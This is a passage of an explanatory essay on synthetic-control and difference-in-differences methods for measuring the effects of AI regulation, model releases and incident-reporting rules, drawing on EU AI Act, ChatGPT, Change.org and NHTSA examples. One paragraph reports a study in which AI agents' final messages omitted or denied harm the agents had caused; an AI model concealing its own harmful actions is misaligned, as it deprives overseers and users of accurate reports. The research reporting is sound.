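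The GDPR estimate is a little more informative because the fit was closer and no comparable spending programme accompanied the law. One would expect a fall if compliance took money away from research, but this one, of 4.6 points with a p-value of 0.25, may well be chance. The result also depends on which patents are counted. EU privacy patents grew by 22.6 percent and American ones by 47.4 percent, but when Tomić and Dragičević kept only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, the growth was 70.9 percent for the EU and 44.2 percent for the US. They suggest that GDPR discouraged low-value filings and left serious research intact. That could be right, but the filter may measure something other than quality, since it counts a partnership between a French and a German company as international but not one between Californians and Texans.

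### Which date is the policy's?

The AI Act has no single start date. According to Fudan University's account of its timetable, the legislative process began in April 2021, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after systems such as ChatGPT appeared. The bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rest was due in August 2026, but the EU was already amending the Act by then.

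The date assigned to a rule can reverse its apparent effect. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines a published index of AI hiring in Europe. The median across 27 countries averaged 2.7 in 2018–20, −3.5 in 2021–23 and 7.4 in 2024–25. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a fall of about 6 points if the Act were dated from its proposal in 2021, but a rise of about 11 if it were dated from its adoption in 2024. Neither figure is an estimate of the Act's effect, because the pandemic, higher interest rates and ChatGPT all came in these years.

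The start date also changes what the estimate measures. An estimate that starts in 2021 measures the effect of expecting regulation, including uncertainty about the final text. One that starts in 2025 or 2026 measures the effect of actual obligations on companies that had several years to prepare. Someone deciding whether to repeal a particular requirement mostly needs to know the effect of the obligations.

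Tomić and Dragičević argue that companies responded to the gradual build-up of European AI policy more than to the Act itself. They kept a running count of EU policy documents on AI, which reached 17 between 2005 and 2023, and used it to predict the number of AI patents. With a linear time trend included, the running count explained 89 percent of the variation, against 20 percent for an indicator of whether the Act had arrived. But a running count can only go up, and AI patents were rising steeply worldwide in the same years. An obvious check is whether the EU count predicts American AI patents equally well. If it does, the count is probably just tracking the AI boom.

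If companies did respond early, the synthetic control for the AI Act has the wrong start date, and its weights come from years when the policy was already affecting European patents. Tomić and Dragičević tested a false date three years earlier and found what they call visible anticipation. This supports their argument about gradual build-up but weakens their estimate for 2021.

Moving the start date back to 2017, before the EU's first AI strategy, would remove most of the anticipation. But the period after it would include the pandemic, Britain's departure from the EU and the war in Ukraine, and the analyst would have to fit the weights to years when AI patents were much rarer. A later start date would exclude many of these events but not the anticipation, so there may be no date for the AI Act that avoids both problems.

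Investors at least expected to respond early. In appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), two years before the Act was adopted, they predicted that funding for European AI start-ups would shrink and that some of it would go to start-ups outside the EU and to other technologies. Investors may not do what they say in a survey, especially when they would prefer lighter rules.

GDPR also has two possible start dates, because its text was settled in 2016 and it took effect in 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) marks both on a chart. It summarises *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, in which Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that American investors became less likely to lead funding rounds for EU companies or to fund them alone. If a study used 2018 as the start date, any investors who had pulled back in 2016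 or 2017 would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

### Money that arrived with the rules

The EU spent heavily on technology in the same years. Tomić and Dragičević list the European Chips Act, worth 43 billion euros, and about 15.3 billion euros for digital and industrial research under Horizon Europe. They could not separate the effect of regulation from that of industrial policy because the correlation between the two was above 0.95 for both the AI Act and the Green Deal.

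If regulation and funding have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study would need roughly ten times as much data to make up for this, and the EU provides only one case. Tomić and Dragičević sensibly treat the AI Act result as the combined effect of regulation and funding.

But not all of that funding can explain a gap in 2021. The EU adopted the Chips Act in September 2023, so it could have affected patents in 2021 only if companies anticipated it. The research money is a more plausible explanation because Horizon Europe began in 2021.

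The overlap is worse in later years. In 2025 the EU announced a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of AI investment, 150 billion of it from private investors. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* reports that venture funding for European AI companies rose from just over 10 billion dollars in 2024 to about 17.5 billion in 2025, and asks whether the capital was coming anyway. The same question applies to the AI Act, whose first bans also took effect in 2025. An analyst looking only at funding might conclude that investors responded well to the bans.

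The totals can also depend on a few deals. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* notes that infrastructure took 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28 percent in EU member states alone. A researcher who fits a synthetic control to a series like this might attribute a change to legislation when one investor's decision caused it.

### Donors that sell to the EU

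Britain and Switzerland have a combined weight of 0.32 in the synthetic EU for the AI Act. Neither has adopted the Act, but companies in both countries that sell AI products to EU customers have to follow its rules. If the Act changed British and Swiss patenting by as much as it changed the EU's, the synthetic EU would include 32 percent of the effect, and the estimate would be too small by that amount. The bias could be larger, because American companies also sell to the EU and the United States has a weight of 0.50.

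The real spillover is probably smaller. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the Act would change how chatbots and some large online platforms work worldwide but have only a moderate influence on regulation elsewhere. Bologa writes in *Burying the Brussels Effect* that Switzerland wants rules compatible with the EU's without copying them, while Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law. Norway was in the donor pool but received no weight. It should still be excluded from the pool for any later period because it will have the same policy as the EU.

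Britain's departure from the EU in 2020, shortly before the AI Act was proposed, also complicates the comparison. Tomić and Dragičević report that Britain's AI patents grew by 51 percent while the EU's grew by 87 percent, and they count this as evidence against the idea that regulation holds innovation back. But if leaving the EU hurt British research, it also lowered the synthetic EU and made the real EU look better. Britain has a weight of 0.22 in the synthetic EU, so its share would have to have fallen by about 17 points to produce the whole estimate of 3.8. Brexit can therefore explain only part of the estimate. The same caution applies to Ion (2025), who used Britain as the unregulated comparison for France in a study of how businesses adopt AI.

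Using patent shares as the outcome may also create spillover. If the outcome is each country's share of all patents in a field, the shares add up to 100 percent, so any gain for the EU lowers the share of other countries. If the United States made up half of the synthetic EU and lost the 1 point that the EU gained, the synthetic EU would fall by half a point and the gap would be 1.5 points. Counts per person or per researcher would avoid this.

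### Start-ups, medical devices and share prices

Start-up data look worse for the EU. Among more than 55,000 AI companies founded between 2005 and 2023, the number of new ones in the EU fell relative to the United States after the AI Act was proposed in April 2021. This is the most direct evidence that the proposal discouraged people from starting companies. Founders who can choose where to register may well react to a proposal years before it becomes law.

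But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period after the proposal. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research at the US Census Bureau that found a sudden jump in applications to start AI businesses in 2023. If the release encouraged more new companies in the United States than in Europe, the EU would have fallen behind that year even without the AI Act. Limiting the comparison to the period before ChatGPT would help, but it would leave only about 19 months after the proposal. A relative fall already clear by the autumn of 2022 would be much stronger evidence that the proposal had an effect than one that appeared in 2023.

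*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined six years of data on approvals of medical devices that use AI, related patents and venture funding. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, although average values in one dataset differed between EU and non-EU countries. Medical devices already had to meet strict safety rules, so the prospect of more may have mattered less than in other industries.

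Share prices suggest that some companies expected to benefit. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines returns around the April 2021 proposal and finds that they were higher for companies that combined a larger presence in the EU with faster AI hiring. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, where the rules would be strictest. Few other events are likely to have affected returns in such a short window, so the study is less vulnerable than the others to timing problems. But it measures how some companies did relative to others, not how much AI research Europe would have had without the Act.

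These findings conflict less than they seem. Experience with EU rules helps established companies and is a barrier for new ones, so the same proposal could raise the share prices of established companies, discourage start-ups and leave the number of patents roughly unchanged, because large companies file so many of them. The Act would then burden new entrants without reducing innovation much overall. This account is plausible, but so far the evidence for each part comes from a different dataset with a different weakness.

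A comparison within the EU might do better, because the Act treats AI systems differently according to their risk. Start-ups with high-risk products would be the treated group and those with low-risk products the donors. Both had access to much the same European funding and went through the release of ChatGPT. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* classified 628 German AI start-ups this way and found no difference in private funding between the risk levels so far, but it compares them at a single point in time instead of following them from before the proposal. Spillover would remain a problem, because the investors in the 2022 survey expected to move money from high-risk to low-risk AI. Each euro moved would count twice, as a loss to the treated group and a gain to its donors.

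## Can the effect of a model release be measured when nearly everyone gets the model?

The EU AI Act leaves some countries outside its reach, so an analyst can at least look for donors abroad. A worldwide model release leaves very few possible donors. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had more than 100 million users within two months. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries without access. These countries would be unsuitable donors for a synthetic control for Britain.

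If the donors also got the model, the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic control can miss some or all of the model's effect. Suppose a release raises harm by 3 in period 4 of the running example, in the treated unit and in both donors. Harm is then 19 in the treated unit and 17 and 25 in the donors, so the synthetic control is 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 25 = 19 and the gap is zero. If the release had raised harm by only 1 in each donor, the gap would have been 2. The effect on the donors is the spillover in the earlier decomposition of the gap. Comparing heavy and light users of a model therefore measures only how much more the heavy users changed.

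### Words as donors

Everyone could use ChatGPT, but it overused only some words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used this difference to build a synthetic control in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The treated units are words ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", the donors are other words, and the outcome is the share of podcast episodes each month that contain the word. The latest version covers 824,634 English-language episodes from 2017 to April 2026. The researchers used a classifier to remove scripted episodes, because the hosts might be reading text written by ChatGPT.

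To find the words that ChatGPT overuses, Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written before its release. Each word's score compares how often it appears in the edited and original texts:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of texts containing the word. A score of zero means that editing leaves the word about as common as before. "Delve" scored highest. In one set of scientific abstracts, editing by GPT-3.5 raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" about 380-fold.

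The donors had to be words whose use ChatGPT had probably not changed. Yakura and colleagues first removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who say "delve" more may say "explore" less. They then kept the half of the remaining words with scores nearest zero, and from these chose the 100 whose use before the release was most similar to that of "delve". The weights come from six years of smoothed monthly data.

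| Podcasts | "Delve" against its synthetic control, months 13–18 after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | not given |

The 44 percent rise has a 95 percent interval of 22 to 63 percent. The placebo test for science and technology gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.010, the smallest possible with 100 placebo words. The order of the categories also makes sense, since technology podcast hosts probably took up ChatGPT earlier than sports podcast hosts.

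The gap peaked around the middle of 2024, soon after GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT's free users and when people were starting to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Newer models also use the word less. The multiplier fell from 380 to 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which removes "delve" slightly more often than it adds it.

New models could explain why use of the word returned to its old level, but probably not why it fell as much as 35 percent below the synthetic control. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers now avoid the word, which is plausible. But the synthetic control's weights were at least three years old by then, and the largest fall came in the sample where use of the word had hardly risen. Weights that were no longer accurate would produce the same pattern.

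### Twenty-eight earlier dates

Yakura and colleagues also checked whether the words most typical of ChatGPT were already spreading before its release. For the 36 words in the top 1 percent of scores, they estimated how much the slope of each word's gap changed at a given date. At the actual release date, the slope rose by an average of about 0.03 in base-10 logarithms per year, which puts a word about 11 percent above its earlier trend after 18 months. The slope rose for 28 of the 36 words.

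They then tried 28 earlier dates, each at least 18 months before ChatGPT came out. The average change in slope was 0.0004, which is almost zero. This is good evidence against the idea that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already in fashion, but the result is for the average of the 36 words, not for "delve" alone.

The 28 dates amount to far fewer than 28 separate tests. If they are consecutive months, their 18-month windows cover only 45 months in total, so at most two windows can avoid overlapping. Yakura and colleagues also seem to have rerun only the regression at each date, using synthetic controls whose weights were fitted to those same months. That fitting had already minimized the gaps in that period, so flat slopes are partly to be expected. Fitting new weights on the data before each false date would be a harder test.

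The change in slope was largest with a start date of September 2023, ten months after the release. Slow adoption would explain this, since people need time to pick up a word. The delay also means the data are better evidence of a change during the year after the release than at the release itself.

### Were the donor words unaffected?

Yakura and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an effect on the donors, because ChatGPT might have shifted all of language a little. Such an effect could explain the whole 44 percent rise only if ChatGPT had lowered the synthetic "delve" by 31 percent (1 ÷ 1.44 is 0.69). That is hard to believe, because the donors are words ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. If it had lowered the synthetic "delve" by 5 percent, the true rise would be 37 percent, which hardly changes the conclusion.

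A word with a score near zero can still be a bad donor. The score measures what the models do when they edit a text, but the release also changed what people talk about. In the same podcasts, "prompt" became more common after 2022, as did technical words such as "gpu" and "vector". Technology hosts now talk about AI much more, which can spread a word even if its score is near zero. Donors that rose for this reason would make the estimate for "delve" too small. Only a handful of words receive weight, so a reader can look them up and judge whether the increase in talk about AI would have affected them.

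Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, which is weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't affect the neutral words either. But Yakura and colleagues also used neutral words as donors for the avoided words, so their comparison would miss a fall common to both groups.

They argue that the finding stands even if ChatGPT affected the donors, because the difference between favoured and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. This is a fair defence of the claim that speech has moved towards ChatGPT's vocabulary. But if the donors were affected, the 44 percent is only relative to them, and we can't use it to work out how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed.

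An experiment with 496 people avoids the problem by using random assignment, which requires no assumptions about donors. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words within minutes, but it doesn't measure how much of the rise in "delve" came about this way.

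### Screening donors with forecasts

The selection rules for "delve" rely on knowledge of how ChatGPT edits text. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee designed their spillover detection for cases where the analyst knows less, such as a new feature on a large platform with thousands of possible donors. Their method screens donors by how well earlier donor data forecast each donor's first value after the policy.

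The analyst forecasts each donor's value by regressing it on all the donors' values one period earlier, then either drops donors that fall outside a prediction interval, such as 80 percent, or keeps the few with the smallest errors. An 80 percent interval will wrongly drop about one good donor in five, but this does little harm if the remaining donors still reflect the same hidden causes.

The forecast requires the assumptions Zeitler and colleagues made about hidden causes, and also that nothing unusual happens to those causes during the forecast period. A shared shock then would make the outcomes of good donors differ from their forecasts too, so the analyst has to assume that any difference comes from the policy.

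O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee tested donor screening on simulated pools of 1,000 donors, where the policy had lowered the outcomes of 800 by 2. Treating every donor as valid gave an average bias of 1.6. Screening removed nearly all of the bias caused by invalid donors when the noise was low or moderate, but it did badly when the noise was about as large as the spillover. Averaging the data over five periods fixed most of this problem. When a hidden cause shifted at the same time as the policy, screening removed valid donors and the estimate was biased again. A slightly later shift did no harm, because screening uses only the first period after the policy starts.

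The screen can also pass donors that the rule affected. In one of the earlier histories for the running example, a rule moved 1 unit of harm to each of the two donors, which would otherwise have recorded 13 and 21. Both had been rising by 2 a period, so a forecast from the earlier data gives 14 and 22, exactly what they recorded. Both donors pass because a shared dip of 1 unit below the forecast offset the spillover.

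The bigger difficulty with a model release is that its effects can build slowly. "Delve" took more than a year to reach its peak, and donor words would presumably react just as slowly, so a forecast for the first month would not reveal that they had been affected. O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee suggest using longer averages when spillover arrives late, but six years of monthly data give only six yearly averages, far too few to forecast 100 donors. And if the screen did work and the release had affected every donor, the screen would remove them all.

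### A writing tool that reached Australia late

Sometimes a company delays a release in a few places. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access at the start of October, about eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects.

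Petitions changed a lot but didn't do any better. The median petition grew by 54 words, from 110 before the tool, and its reading level rose by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became 23 percent more similar to one another. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −6.4 to +1.3, so at most a small improvement remains possible.

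These figures come from difference-in-differences with Australia as the only comparison. As a check, Corpus and colleagues ran a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late but had followed different trends beforehand. Its result agreed with the main analysis. With three donors, a placebo test can't give a p-value below 0.25, so the check is useful mainly for showing that the result doesn't depend on Australia alone, and it can't show that if Australia received nearly all the weight.

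The main weakness is the small number of countries. Viral campaigns can sharply change petition data. In March 2023, for example, protests against an oil-drilling project made "stop" much more common in petition titles. A campaign confined to Australia that autumn could have raised the number of comments there and made the tool look harmful elsewhere. Such a campaign is much less likely to have made petitions in three other countries 50% longer.

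The jump in Australia when it got the tool is more convincing than any of the intervals. Before the tool, fewer than 1 percent of petition titles contained the word "implement". The share jumped in the United States, Britain and Canada in October, then in Australia around December, and in 2024 it was 4 to 5 percent in all four countries. To produce this pattern, an unrelated event would have had to affect the first three countries in October and Australia around December. A single worldwide release doesn't allow this check.

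People in all four countries could already paste a petition into ChatGPT, and Corpus and colleagues assume that they did so at similar rates. The study therefore estimates only the added effect of a convenient built-in tool, which is probably what another platform considering such a tool wants to know. It doesn't measure how ChatGPT itself affected petitions.

### Taking ChatGPT away from one country

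Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. For those few weeks, Italy did not have the model, and the donors were neighbouring countries that did.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tested whether Italians got around Italy's block on ChatGPT. They used a generalised synthetic control. Instead of fitting weights to the donor countries, this method estimates shared factors from the other EU countries, then estimates Italy's loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects Italy. It still assumes that the loadings stay constant.

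Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 0 to 100 index on the first working day of the ban, and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, hardly changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9 percent through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block (p = 0.039). So some Italians probably kept using ChatGPT, much as people posting deepfakes found other forums after MrDeepfakes closed.

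This makes the ban's effect on work hard to interpret. If half of ChatGPT's users bypassed the block without losing any time, the ban would appear to have half the effect of losing ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore describe their later estimates as a lower bound. But bypassing a block takes time, and they had earlier blamed that lost time for a fall in programmers' output. If the workaround lowers output, the measured effect could be larger than the effect of losing ChatGPT, or have the opposite sign.

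The findings on output also changed between the two versions, though both used difference-in-differences to estimate them. The 2023 paper followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in the first two working days. The 2024 version, which replaced it, followed more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers, however, became 8 or 9 percent more likely to do productive work on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these programmers may have been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

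The versions use different outcome measures and comparison countries, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the result for the same week changed from a large loss to a small gain for some users. Four working days before Easter provide little evidence. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available, so the ban at most shows what happened when people lost one of several AI products.

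Removing a model also does not return people to their situation before its release. By April 2023 Italians had used ChatGPT for four months. Some had come to rely on it for work, and others had learned things from it that they would retain. People in a country that had never had ChatGPT would have done neither.

### Five months between releases

The study of "delve" depended on most chatbot users using the same model, GPT-3.5, for about 18 months. Yakura and colleagues call this a rare window of measurement. Companies now replace their models much faster.

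Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first model from the company's most capable tier that anyone could use, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Version 5.1 followed, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 22 weeks after the June launch. An analyst with monthly data would have at most five data points between versions 5 and 5.2, and fewer if version 5.1 counts as a new treatment.

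For the November release, an analyst who wanted a pre-intervention period in which people already had Fable 5 would also have to use those five figures. In the earlier example of donors that move up or down at random, there is still a 70 percent chance after five periods that at least one of 38 donors matches the treated unit exactly by luck.

Starting the fit before June gives a longer series but mixes the effects of the two releases. Suppose the June release raises some outcome by 1 a month for ten months, and the November release has no effect. A synthetic control fitted to data from before June shows a gap of 5 in November and 10 the following April. An analyst who credits the November release with the whole increase in the gap after its launch would report an effect of 5, all of it caused by the June release. To separate the two effects, the analyst has to know how the effect of the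 June release would have grown without the November one. A donor can provide this only if it received the first model but not the second.

Even the period just after the June launch is hard to use for measuring the release's effect. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable Fable 5 for all its customers to comply. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* had reported at launch that most subscribers would need to pay with credits from 23 June. Any study using monthly data would average over these changes.

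If Anthropic had been able to limit the suspension to foreign nationals, Americans would have kept the model and served as a comparison. But everyone lost it at once, so the suspension lacks donors, just as the release does.

A release's effect may still be measurable for outcomes that change quickly. Daily data could show whether a release changes the length of conversations or the number of refused requests within a week, before the next version arrives. For slower outcomes, such as how people speak or what they earn, it makes more sense to treat the whole series of releases as one treatment. The result is then an estimate of the effect of access to a company's latest model, whichever version that is, and can't show which version was responsible.

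### A stronger model with new safeguards

The release of Fable 5 introduced a new model and a new safety policy at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes guardrails that send certain questions, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to another model, Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. The stronger model might increase harm while the guardrails reduce it, so a gap after 9 June would combine both effects.

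Some invented figures show why even a perfect synthetic control wouldn't separate them. They give harmful incidents per million conversations under each combination:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 6 |
| New model | 16 | 9 |

The release takes the company from 10 to 9. A good synthetic control estimates the 10, the company records the 9, and the gap is −1. Nobody observes the 6 or the 16, so the analyst can't tell this case from one in which neither the model nor the safeguards made much difference.

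Knowing all four numbers wouldn't settle how to divide the credit either, because the effect of the new safeguards depends on which model they are used with. They prevent 4 incidents per million with the old model and 7 with the new one, because there are more incidents to prevent with the new model.

Mythos 5 probably doesn't let us observe the 16, even though Anthropic released it alongside Fable 5 and it is the same model without some of the safeguards. Only authorised organisations can use it. They presumably ask different questions from the general public and have more to lose by misusing the answers, so a low incident rate among them wouldn't show what the public would have done.

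The combined effect, −1, is the right estimate for someone asking whether the launch made people safer or less safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic at first considered the model too dangerous to release, so a public launch without safeguards was probably never an option. Another company deciding whether to copy the guardrails needs to know what they would achieve on its own model, and should look for a date on which a company changed its safeguards without changing the model.

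### Letting some people wait

Companies could greatly reduce most of these problems by staggering a model's release, as they already do to some extent. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos to a small group of partners in April 2026, then to several hundred organisations that work on infrastructure, before the general release in June.

The organisations still waiting in May could serve as donors, but not very good ones. Anthropic chose who went first, and an organisation that runs critical infrastructure probably faces more attacks than one that doesn't. The benefits can also spill over. If an early user finds a flaw in widely used software and its maker fixes it, the organisations without access become safer too, which makes the model look less useful than it is.

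Randomizing the order in which regions receive a model would solve the selection problem. Suppose a company divides its market into 20 regions and picks 10 at random to receive the model first. There are 184,756 equally likely ways to choose them, so a placebo test can produce p-values far below 0.05, the smallest possible with a single treated region. Because the choice is random, these p-values are true probabilities. Synthetic controls would still be useful because they can adjust for chance differences between the regions.

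Delaying a release in whole regions usually works better than delaying it for individual users, because users talk to each other, sign each other's petitions and listen to the same podcasts. The delay also has to be long enough for the effect to appear. Eleven weeks was long enough to detect a change in the wording of petitions, but would have been too short to detect a change in the use of "delve". A company may not want to hold back a product for a year while its rivals sell theirs. People in the waiting regions would also use the rivals' models, so the comparison would measure what the new model adds to those already available.

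A company could randomly vary how cautiously its model treats ambiguous requests from different users, which would at least show how often the safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. No company should switch off protection against dangerous requests for a random half of its users.

Some of this evidence may already exist inside companies. Change.org ran an A/B test of its writing tool for 26 weeks before the full launch. Such tests normally give a feature to a random share of users. Corpus and colleagues had to leave those weeks out of their estimates and compare countries instead, because they didn't know which users had the tool and Change.org kept changing its instructions to the model.

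## Do incident data mean the same thing before and after?

Studies of AI harm mostly have to rely on recorded incidents, such as news stories collected in a database, crash reports filed with a regulator or cases that companies publish. If a new model or its safety policy also changes which incidents people record, the data can mislead an analyst even if the release was randomised. The recording term in the earlier decomposition of the gap represents this change in recording, and with incident data it can be larger than the policy's effect.

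### Three parts of an incident count

As Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain, a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. In symbols,

$$R_{jt}=E_{jt}\times h_{jt}\times q_{jt}.$$

$R_{jt}$ is the expected number of recorded incidents for unit $j$ in period $t$, $E_{jt}$ is exposure, $h_{jt}$ is the number of harmful incidents per unit of exposure, and $q_{jt}$ is the probability that someone records a harmful incident.

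Suppose a chatbot would have had 16 recorded incidents without a rule, as in the running example. The rule could change any of the three parts:

| What the rule did | Conversations (millions) | Harmful incidents per million | Share recorded | Harmful incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| Drove users away | 8.125 | 4 | 40% | 32.5 | 13 |
| Made conversations safer | 10 | 3.25 | 40% | 32.5 | 13 |
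| Narrowed the definition of an incident | 10 | 4 | 32.5% | 40 | 13 |
| Made conversations safer and required reporting | 10 | 2 | 80% | 20 | 16 |

In the last row the rule halves the harm, but the count doesn't move.

Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, rose from 2 to 12 over the same two years. That sixfold rise is the product of three changes: the number of conversations tripled, the share that were harmful fell to 0.56 of its earlier level,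 and the number of entries per harmful conversation rose 3.6-fold.

These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published percentages to every chatbot. Half of the 2025 entries are safety tests or general warnings rather than cases involving individual people, and excluding them lowers the recording factor from 3.6 to 1.8. With either factor, someone looking only at the database would think chatbots had become more dangerous per conversation, while the estimates suggest they had become less dangerous.

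A new model can even change the share of its harm that people notice. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as deleting files or sending payments. When an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 sessions. With GPT-5.6-luna, this happened in 18 of 49 sessions. If a company learned about harm only from these messages, switching from the first model to the second would raise the share recorded from 43 to 63 percent, so recorded harm could rise even if actual harm did not.

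### The crash-reporting order of June 2025

Cars provide the clearest example of a change in how incidents are recorded. Since 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it.

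NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle, minor property damage only | Companies report every crash | Companies report it if they expect damage above $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
| Crash that leads to a tow-away | Reportable for both kinds of system | Reportable on that ground only for automated driving |
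| Crash that several companies know about | Each company reports it | One company reports it, unless another has different information |

Some crashes are as likely as before but no longer appear in the data. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another driver hitting an automated car and causing less than $1,000 of damage, with no serious consequences.

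The change may affect many crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* forecast about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year under the new rules. Nearly half of these, 2,615, would involve property damage without a tow-away, a hospital visit or any other serious consequence. This is the category whose definition changed, though the forecast doesn't show how many crashes the threshold removes.

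The regulator keeps separate data files for reports before and after the change. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the later file contains everything companies have submitted since 16 June 2025, so it can include a crash from early June that was reported late. The public files give the month of a crash but not the day, so an analyst who wants a monthly series should group crashes by the month they happened and probably leave out June 2025.

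The form changed too, and the published charts now sort crashes by the system in use at the time. Earlier charts sorted them by the system the car was equipped with. NHTSA adds that companies had sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving in their reports. An apparent shift from the first to the second could therefore be due entirely to better labelling.

### When a shared change cancels out

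A change in recording that applies to every company can leave the estimated effect unchanged, because the donors' records change as well. Suppose the policy has no effect in period 4 of the running example, so the treated unit has 16 incidents and the donors have 14 and 22. If every company now records half as many, the figures become 8, 7 and 11. The synthetic control is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 11 = 8, so the gap is still zero.

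It works less well when the policy has an effect. If the true figure for the treated unit is 13, the company records 6.5, and the gap is −1.5 instead of −3. The percentage effect is the same, a fall of about 19 percent. An analyst who expects this problem can fit the weights to the logarithm of the outcome. If recording changes by the same factor $c$ everywhere, then

$$\ln(cY_{1t})-\sum_j w_j\ln(cY_{jt})=\ln Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_j\ln Y_{jt},$$

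because the weights sum to one and the $\ln c$ terms cancel. (This doesn't work for months with no incidents, since zero has no logarithm.)

A reporting rule that applies to every unit can still change their recorded counts by different factors. Suppose half of the treated unit's incidents are too minor to count under a new threshold, but only a quarter of each donor's are. With no policy effect, the treated unit records 8 incidents and the donors record 10.5 and 16.5. The synthetic control is 12, so the gap is −4.

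Something similar is likely with the crash-reporting order. Other drivers probably bump into robotaxis in city traffic at low speed more often than they do automated lorries on motorways, so the damage threshold would remove more robotaxi crashes from the data. The end of duplicate reports would affect crash counts most where one company makes the vehicle and another supplies the software. Makers of driver-assistance systems are now poor donors for makers of automated vehicles, because only the driver-assistance makers stopped reporting crashes whose sole serious consequence was a tow-away.

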